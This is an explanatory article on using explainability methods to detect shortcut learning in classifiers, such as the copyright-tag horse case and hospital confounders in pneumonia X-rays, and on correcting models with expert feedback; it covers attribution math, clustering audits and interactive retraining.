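# Using explanations to correct models with expert knowledge and to learn from trained models

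## Two uses of a model's explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. A modern neural network computes a prediction from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it made a decision just by reading them. An explanation method condenses the computation into something a person can inspect, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph or a list of the words that moved a score. These explanations have two main uses. An explanation reveals when a model relies on evidence that an expert knows is irrelevant, and can help to fix the fault. It can also suggest a scientific hypothesis when a model is accurate for reasons that no expert has described.

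The best-known case of the first use is an image classifier that relied on a copyright tag to recognise some horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. It compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools many local image measurements into one long vector and separates the classes with a linear rule. On certain horse pictures, the explanation of the Fisher vector classifier concentrated on a copyright tag in the lower left corner, and about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the output changed to "horse".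 Erasing the tag left the neural network's output almost unchanged. The benchmark's images came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants noticed for many years.

The second use is to learn from a trained model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers expected it to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease, but the explanation pointed to the fragments' lengths.

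In both cases, someone works out which evidence a model uses and compares it with what experts know. A disagreement can mean that the model is wrong, that the experts' knowledge is incomplete, or that the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model uses. In the horse example, the model is clearly wrong, because erasing the copyright tag changed the output and the tag is not part of a horse. In the blood test example, the hope is that the experts' knowledge is incomplete, but Goodfire warns that fragment length might only track some artefact of data collection, in which case the model would be wrong here too.

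The third reading is hard to rule out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method.

Even with a faithful explanation, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong or the expert is ignorant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, recount a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model for prioritizing pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although doctors know that it raises the risk. The pattern in the hospital records was real, because patients with asthma had received better care and so had done better. A hospital that acted on the model's ranking would have put those patients at grave risk.

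### Tools for explaining a prediction

Many explanations of single predictions are attributions, which give each part of the input (such as a pixel, a word or a DNA base) a score for how much it contributed to the output. The scores for an image can be drawn over it as a heatmap. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the parts of the input.

The cheapest attribution is the input gradient,

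$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when part $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel. The trouble is that a score can depend heavily on a feature and still be flat at the point in question. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-line example: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends on nothing except $x$.

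Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$, for instance a black image, to the actual input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, and its results depend on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even though black pixels are also features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,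 2026) points out.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$ (typically activation times weight):

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

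If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes back 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. The rule conserves relevance from layer to layer, so the final pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. Practical variants adjust the fraction, for instance by adding a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It covers a patch $p$ with a neutral value, runs the model again and records the drop in the score, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } p})$. A photograph with a grey square in it may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Occlusion can also miss patches that matter, because it leaves the rest of the image in place. If an image had two copyright tags and either was enough for "horse", covering one at a time would produce a drop near zero for each.

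A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what it is about that place that matters, a limit that Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, note for attribution in general. Concept vectors go some way towards filling the gap. A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to something people can name. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the recipe. Collect images with and without the concept, record the activations $a$ that they produce at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights are the concept vector $v$. The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

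$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v ,$$

where $f(a)$ is the score as computed from that layer onwards. The images should all come from one class. Otherwise $v$ blends the concept with whatever distinguishes the classes.

Someone has to think of a concept before computing a vector for it, which makes it harder to find something new. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need the concepts in advance. It is a second network, trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum $a \approx \sum_k z_k d_k$ over a large dictionary of directions $d_k$, with almost all the coefficients $z_k$ equal to zero. A person can then inspect the few active features and work out what each one stands for. Goodfire's researchers used a sparse autoencoder on the blood-test model.

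A counterfactual for an input $x$ is the closest input $x^*$ for which the model outputs a different class. For images, $x^*$ must also look like a real picture, because otherwise the search tends to return faint, noise-like changes that flip the output but from which a person learns nothing. Delzer and Bender demonstrate counterfactuals on a smile classifier trained on pictures in which the boldness of a watermark correlated with the label. For a face that isn't smiling, one counterfactual turns the mouth up. Another leaves the mouth unchanged and darkens the watermark, which suggests that the model uses the watermark.

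### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. The heatmap on the copyright tag was faithful but not at all plausible. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values and found that guided backpropagation still produced much the same maps, a result that Sarpong and Commey count among the strongest criticisms of the method. A network with random weights has learned nothing about horses, so a map that barely changes after the replacement is poor evidence of what the trained network uses, however sensible it looks.

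An explanation's plausibility is easy to judge, but its faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no record of the model's actual reasons to compare it with. Beckh and colleagues observe that some researchers have tested explanations by whether they help users, but an explanation that makes a model easier to understand need not be correct. Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5. They attribute much of this difference to assumptions built into the methods, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

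A practitioner who picks the method whose heatmaps look most sensible will tend to filter out the disagreements with their expectations that would have revealed a fault in the model or something new to learn from it. The sports car experiment is a better guide because it tested how changing the supposed evidence affected the output.

### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the model. The particular feature involved, here the copyright tag, is the confounder. High test accuracy obtained through a shortcut is called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading its questioner's reactions.

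Developers normally test a model on examples held back from the same collection as the training data, so any shortcut in the collection is also in the test. On PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier had a mean average precision (a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks the right images first) of 59.99 over all twenty classes, well behind the neural network's 72.12. On horses it scored 80.45 against the network's 81.60, which would have given no reason to suspect a shortcut.

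Splitting the data by class and confounder makes the problem visible. The shares below come from a benchmark built by Delzer and Bender, in which 98% of each class falls into its majority group. Of the two idealised models, one uses only the confounder, and the other uses only the object and is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Share of data | Confounder-only model | Object-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
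| Class A, confounder absent | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| Class A, confounder present | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Class B, confounder absent | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Class B, confounder present | 49% | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on similar data | | 98% | 95% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 95% |
| Worst group accuracy | | 0% | 95% |

Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The confounder-only model scores 98% on data like the training data, so a developer who chooses by test accuracy will prefer it to the better model. On data with four groups of equal size, it scores 50%, which is chance level.

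Real models show the same pattern. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of images of handwritten digits. Its shade depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 55% on the test set. Without the squares, accuracy was 98% and 96%.

Group accuracies would show whether a model relies on a confounder, but someone has to know what the confounder is before sorting the data by it. The groups can also be too small to measure accuracy precisely. Delzer and Bender's benchmark sets aside 200 images for choosing between models, with only two in each minority group, so a minority group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

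### How the two uses developed

Technical work on correcting models goes back further than work on learning from them. In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun showed that penalising large input gradients during training can improve a network's performance on new data, and from 2007 Zaidan and others trained text classifiers on passages that people had marked as reasons for a label. In 2017 Ross and colleagues combined the two ideas in a training objective that penalises a network for relying on parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its implicit rules generalise well and conform to what domain experts know.

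Lapuschkin and colleagues considered both correcting models and learning from them in 2019. People who know what a decision should rest on can judge the model, and people who don't know but can trust the system may infer new knowledge from it. Their example was a classifier that finds splice sites in gene sequences, whose explanations show which sequence motifs were decisive. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo developed the second use into a programme in their January 2026 essay, *Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners*. They argue that models which outperform human theories contain representations worth extracting, provided that researchers combine explanation with causal reasoning and check that the explanations are faithful. They give examples, many from fluid mechanics, but do not measure how often such extraction succeeds.

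The two programmes start from different assumptions about whether experts or the model are likely to be right. If a right reason must by definition agree with expert knowledge, every disagreement counts against the model, and a training penalty can remove it. If such a penalty had been applied to the Alzheimer's model because the literature pointed to methylation, it would have suppressed the fragment-length signal before anyone had tested it.

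## Detecting that a model relies on the wrong evidence

To check a model for shortcuts, an auditor usually starts by looking at heatmaps for a few individual predictions, then groups the explanations of a whole dataset to find patterns that a small sample would miss. An expert works out what the members of each group have in common and whether it is legitimate evidence. If it isn't, the auditor adds the suspected feature to some inputs, removes it from others, and measures how the model's outputs or accuracy change. Skipping this experiment is risky because a heatmap can highlight a feature that the model ignores.

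### From single heatmaps to clusters

Looking at heatmaps one at a time takes little effort, but it is easy to miss the images that reveal a problem. The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so ten randomly chosen horse heatmaps have roughly a one in ten chance of including no tag. If a confounder is on one image in a hundred, more than a third of random samples of a hundred heatmaps will not include it. People also overlook things that are in the sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes by hand and missed a shortcut in the neural network, the model that had looked sound on horses.

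They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method that sorts a large set of heatmaps into groups of similar ones. Delzer and Bender spell out the computation:

1. Compute a heatmap $h_i$ for every image of interest, for example all the images of one class, and shrink the heatmaps to a common small size.
2. Build a similarity graph with one node per heatmap. Connect each heatmap to its nearest neighbours with weight $s_{ij} = \exp(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and give all other pairs weight 0.
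3. Collect the weights in a matrix $S$ and compute the graph's Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's total weight. Take the eigenvectors that belong to the $k$ smallest eigenvalues.
4. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns. Row $i$ now describes heatmap $i$ with $k$ numbers instead of thousands. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on the rows.
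5. Show the clusters to an expert, who labels each one with the strategy it represents.

The eigenvectors help because $L$ takes a list with one number per node and subtracts from each number the weighted average of the neighbouring nodes' numbers. Suppose that, of four heatmaps, 1 and 2 resemble each other, 3 and 4 resemble each other, and there are no links between the pairs. The lists $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ are then both eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, because every node has the same number as its neighbours. With these lists as columns, the heatmaps' rows are $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$, so the four heatmaps share two points. Real groups have a few weak links between them, so the eigenvalues are close to zero and the points form tight clouds. A jump in the sorted eigenvalues, called an eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are.

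Delzer and Bender demonstrate the method on handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all other images white, so that every red image is a zero. The heatmaps of the zeros form two clusters. In one, the model classifies by colour, which is the shortcut, and in the other by the shape of the digit.

Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in this example, so a heatmap that highlights the stroke of a red zero can't show which of them the model used. Computing attributions at a deeper layer of the network can distinguish them, because separate channels there tend to respond to separate concepts. If one channel responded to redness and another to closed loops, a zero classified by colour might have relevances of 5 and 1 on them, and a zero classified by shape 1 and 5, even though their pixel heatmaps looked alike. Clustering these attributions would separate the two zeros.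 However, the expert can't view deep-layer attributions as a picture, and has to infer what a cluster means from the images in it.

On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier. In one cluster, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on the copyright tag, with portrait images in one cluster and landscape images in the other. A single concept can therefore span several clusters, and SpRAy doesn't determine which clusters reflect legitimate evidence. The tag is clearly not legitimate evidence for a horse, but whether hurdles are depends on where people will use the classifier.

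Manual inspection had missed a shortcut that the neural network used for aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square ones at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

Labelling clusters by hand is slow for a model with thousands of internal components. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work. The method collects the image patches that most activate each neuron and feeds them to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the method can label each neuron with the phrase closest to its patches. An auditor supplies lists of valid and spurious concepts.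 Neurons that match neither list count as unexpected, and a confounder that nobody had thought of would appear among them.

### Insertion and removal tests

An insertion test adds the suspected feature to inputs that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a number. For a feature $c$ that goes with class $j$ in the training data, their spurious score is

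$$P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with } c \text{ added is } j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big).$$

They treat a model as reliant on the feature if the score is above 0.85, and as clean if the score is below 0.1 for every feature and class tested. A removal test takes the feature out instead of adding it. It can fail when the model uses a second feature in place of the missing one, so it is worth running both tests.

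Any edit might also hurt accuracy simply by making the picture strange. Testing a second model on the same edited images helps to rule that out. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Such a model may have no class output to explain, so the paper's method instead splits the model's similarity score for two images into contributions from pairs of patches, one from each image. For two garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score depended on a logo in the lower left corner. Inserting a logo into every image lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier for eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. The accuracy of an ordinary supervised network fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%, so the logo had not made the pictures much harder to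 classify in general. The result is also a reason for caution with SemanticLens, since CLIP could lead it to name a neuron after lettering that happens to be in the neuron's patches.

A flaw in a foundation model can pass to everything built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, using X-rays from two collections. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) was 88.6%. The classifier got every test image from one collection right, but in the other it labelled 40% of the COVID-negative images, of which there were only 25, as COVID-19. The similarity explanations highlighted text annotations on the X-rays, and producing them didn't require diagnoses or knowing which collection an image came from.

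### Shortcuts that nobody can cut out

Many confounders don't have clear edges as a logo does, so the auditor has to change the data as a whole. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on data from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

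At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on that hospital alone.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but erasing the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. These heatmaps explain only the hospital network, so they show that the images contained information about the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it.

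The evidence that the model uses which hospital a patient came from is in another experiment. Zech and colleagues drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every cohort, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
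| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better on those from Indiana. It is less certain that its performance in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays were positive and the confidence intervals overlap. Training at a single hospital would not have been safe either, because a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates. The researchers later discovered that the departments also used scanners from different manufacturers.

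Kauffmann and colleagues found a confounder of this diffuse kind in factory inspection. Their detector flags a product photograph as defective if its pixels are far from those of the nearest defect-free examples. Most of the relevance in its heatmaps fell on the real defects, but some was scattered over the background. Breaking the explanation down by spatial frequency as well as by pixel showed that the background relevance came mostly from the finest detail in the image. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had, if anything, improved.

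For sound recordings, an auditor can remove everything that ought to matter and see how much accuracy is left. Earlier work had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one collection. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) then trained classifiers on five datasets of clinical speech, using either the full recordings or the non-speech segments alone. The scores below are for one of the three sets of audio features they tried. They are weighted F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

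| Dataset and task | Speakers | Full audio | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The results in the table vary more than the paper's title suggests. Classifiers did as well on silence as on speech for dysarthria and depression, but clearly worse on silence for Parkinson's disease. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its row shows only that the recording site can be identified from the audio, and is not evidence about diagnosis. The TORGO result is based on about three people, because a fifth of the speakers were held out for testing. For depression, a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so neither the silence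 classifier nor the speech classifier had learned much.

On TORGO, attributions suggested that the classifier was using loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of all recordings, but the score on silence was still 0.92. Either loudness had never mattered much or other cues replaced it. A classifier trained from scratch on edited data can learn a different shortcut, so this kind of test shows what cues the data contain. To find out which cues a particular model uses, the auditor has to keep the model fixed and edit its inputs.

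### When nobody knows what to look for

In most of these cases, somebody already had a specific suspicion or a second data source for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help a practitioner who has neither. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after planting a confounder in a single class, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They tested four attribution methods, concept vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

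Attributions highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and explained images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. Concept vectors also detected the tag and the stripes. Neither method detected the blur reliably, even when the researchers knew about it.

To simulate an unknown confounder, they explained only images without it and compared the heatmaps of shortcut models with those of clean models. They conclude that these heatmaps would not have alerted a practitioner. But on hand X-rays, the similarity was below 0.4 for three of the four attribution methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Without a comparison between two clean models, we can't tell how much of that difference was due to the tag.

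False alarms are a more practical worry. When an image contained the tag, clean models also produced heatmaps that partly matched the tag-only map, with similarities above 0.4 for every method and dataset. Anyone who found such a heatmap and skipped the insertion test would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions. Explanations lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned about possible confounders and saw concept-vector explanations.

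Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations do contain information about shortcuts, but people can't see it. They trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple synthetic shapes, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using their explanations. On one dataset, the classifier was at least 98% accurate from heatmaps, even for images that lacked the confounder and belonged to unrelated classes. But it had learned from labelled examples of models with the same confounder, which an auditor looking for an unknown confounder does not have.

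Clustering attributions is a better way to find an unknown confounder, since nobody has to guess what it is first and the method runs on the training images, where the confounder is. Adebayo and colleagues did not test it, but it did reveal the padding in the aeroplane images, which nobody had been looking for. However, clustering can only use differences that appear in the attributions, so it will miss a blur that doesn't affect them. It also would not split a class in which every image contains the confounder. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very small minority groups.

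Counterfactuals can reveal some of the dependencies that attributions miss. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that attributions can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, position or colour profile, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent. A counterfactual can show these because it changes the image. In their example, a hair-colour classifier has seen few blond men. When asked for a minimal change to an image of a blond woman that makes the classifier label it "not blond", the method sometimes returns a blond man. The person checking the result only has to see that the hair is still blond, and needs no theory about confounders.

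The search is limited to changes that the image generator can draw, and most of the datasets in that study have a confounder that the researchers knew about in advance. So both methods weaken the negative result but do not overturn it, and an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. Data from a source not used in training, like the Indiana X-rays, can expose a shortcut that no one has thought of, but a drop in accuracy on that data does not show which feature caused it.

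## Collecting an expert's corrections and adding them to the training data

An expert who finds a shortcut knows something the training data do not show, for instance that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses. Collecting more pictures from the same source would not help, because the horses there would have tags too. One remedy is to add or edit training examples to reflect the expert's knowledge, then retrain the model.

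### The interactive loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, build on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. In ordinary active learning, the person supplies labels without seeing what the model has learned. In explanatory interactive learning, the person also sees the model's prediction and an explanation of it, and can correct either. Their algorithm, CAIPI, starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and repeats five steps:

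1. Select an example from the pool, typically one about which the model is uncertain.
2. Predict its label.
3. Explain the prediction.
4. Show the example, prediction and explanation to the person, who corrects whatever is wrong.
5. Add the example to the training set, along with any new examples made from the correction, and retrain.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. For the third step, Teso and Kersting used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the example. The weight of each component, such as a word or an image region, is its attribution. Because the variations are random, the explanation can change from run to run, so they ran LIME ten times and kept the components that appeared most often.

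In CAIPI's fourth step, the person's response depends on whether the model's answer and reasons are right. If the answer is wrong, the person gives the right label and doesn't need to correct the explanation. If both the answer and the reasons are right, no correction is needed. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the components that should not have affected the answer. Ordinary active learning can't handle this last case, because the label is already correct.

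Selecting examples the model is uncertain about is a questionable way to find shortcuts. A model that relies on a tag is likely to be confident about pictures with the tag, so this method may rarely select them. If an auditor has already clustered the heatmaps, showing the expert a few examples from each cluster seems safer.

### Turning a correction into new examples

If $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$ in the explanation, the expert's correction is the set

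$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the expert considers } j \text{ irrelevant} \,\}.$$

For each component in $C$, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example, changing only that component and keeping the label. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples. Unlike a counterfactual, a counterexample doesn't have to change the model's decision.

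A classifier with two inputs shows why this works. Let $s$ be 1 if a picture contains the shape of a horse and −1 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if the picture has a tag and −1 otherwise. The training set consists of a tagged horse, $(s,t) = (1,1)$, and an untagged picture of something else, $(-1,-1)$. The classifier's score is $w_s s + w_t t$. Training finds the smallest weights (lowest $w_s^2 + w_t^2$) that give horses a score of at least 1 and everything else at most −1. Both pictures require $w_s + w_t \ge 1$, so the solution is $w_s = w_t = ½$. The classifier is right about both pictures, but half of the horse's score comes from the tag.

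The expert marks the tag as irrelevant. CAIPI copies the horse picture, removes the tag and keeps the label "horse", which gives the new example $(1,-1)$. The current weights give it a score of ½ − ½ = 0, which is on the decision boundary. Retraining must now also satisfy $w_s - w_t \ge 1$. Adding this to the earlier condition gives $w_s \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_s = 1$ and $w_t = 0$, so the tag no longer affects the score.

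Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing pictures, after adding the kind of misleading corner patch that Ross and colleagues had used on digits. Without corrections, a neural network reached 98% accuracy on the training set and 48% on the test set. One counterexample per training image raised test accuracy to 82%, and five raised it to 86%. These results are close to a best case, since they knew exactly where the patch was and corrected every training image. Using five counterexamples per image also made the training set six times as large.

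In another experiment, Teso and Kersting trained classifiers on grids of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. Two rules fitted every image equally well, so labels alone could not distinguish between them. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Teso and Kersting gave corrections that favoured each rule in turn. A linear classifier designed to use few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. One that spreads its weight over many features hardly changed, so the effect of corrections also depends on the type of model.

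These corrections only teach a model to ignore a feature, which isn't always what the expert wants. In the pneumonia case, randomising asthma would have stopped the model from treating it as a sign of lower risk, but would not have taught it that asthma raises the risk.

### Correcting a model of plant disease

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a biological problem. They placed discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, under a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of wavelength instead of three colours. Some discs came from healthy plants and others from plants they had infected with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 504 of them healthy. About half of the infected samples had visible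 spots.

A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task, so they clustered the network's heatmaps. The network relied on the leaf for healthy samples but on the agar for infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the signal was real, but it would be missing in a field, where plants have no agar under them.

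A plant biologist examined the predictions and explanations and decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. Based on her judgment, the researchers made a mask for every sample that ruled out everything except the leaf. They simulated the interaction instead of running it live, and used the masks in an explanation loss instead of making counterexamples. After retraining, the heatmaps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots, which the first network had mostly ignored.

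There was no test set without the confounder, so the researchers made one by replacing the background of the test images with a uniform average.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The small loss on the original images is expected, because the agar there still indicates the answer. With the background replaced, the corrected network did better than the original network in both versions, and the original network fell to chance in one of them. However, the corrected network scored 8 to 13 points lower than it had on the original images. Either the edited images were harder to classify, or the network still depended partly on the background.

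The correction did not work on ordinary colour versions of the images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network continued to use the background even with penalties from 0.1 to 1,000. This is probably because three colour channels contain less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the agar. On a five-class subset of PASCAL VOC, the same approach moved the heatmaps off the copyright tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

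Schramowski and colleagues also studied trust, using a toy task with 106 people. Participants watched a simulated AI learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. All participants saw the same predictions, but one group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that came to show the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that came to show a wrong one. Overall trust was significantly lower in the group with wrong explanations than in either other group. Correct explanations did not significantly change overall trust compared with no explanations.

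An earlier study by Teso and Kersting suggested a benefit from correct explanations, but it had only 17 participants, all students. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the right rule, compared with 65% with correct explanations and 12% with wrong ones. Participants didn't correct explanations themselves in either study, so we don't know whether being able to correct a model makes people trust it more.

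### What to ask the expert for

Experts can give feedback in ways other than masks, and these differ in how much work they require and how much information they give the model.

| Feedback | What the expert does | What it conveys | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Outlines a region of an image | Where evidence may or may not lie | Slow to draw, and can't separate features in the same place |
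| Text rationale | Marks the words that justify a label | Which words should count | A word's relevance depends on its context |
| Eye gaze | Looks at the input while a tracker records | Roughly where the expert looked for evidence | People also look at things they then dismiss |
| Concept label | Accepts or rejects a concept the model uses | A verdict for every input with that concept | The model's concepts must be recognisable |
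| Judgement on a counterfactual | Says whether the true class has changed | A new labelled example | Requires a good image generator |

Masks are as ambiguous as heatmaps. The overview *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. A mask over the same pixels would rule out both the car and its colour. If an expert can reject the concept "red" instead, the correction rules out only the colour and applies to every image that contains red.

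There is little evidence on how much effort each kind of feedback takes. Teso and Kersting cite earlier studies in which people found text rationales easy to provide, sometimes easier than the labels themselves. But both they and Schramowski and colleagues simulated the corrections, so neither study shows how long a person takes to make one. The overview says that pixel masks take more effort than labels, and that there was no known research on how to request masks only when labels are not enough.

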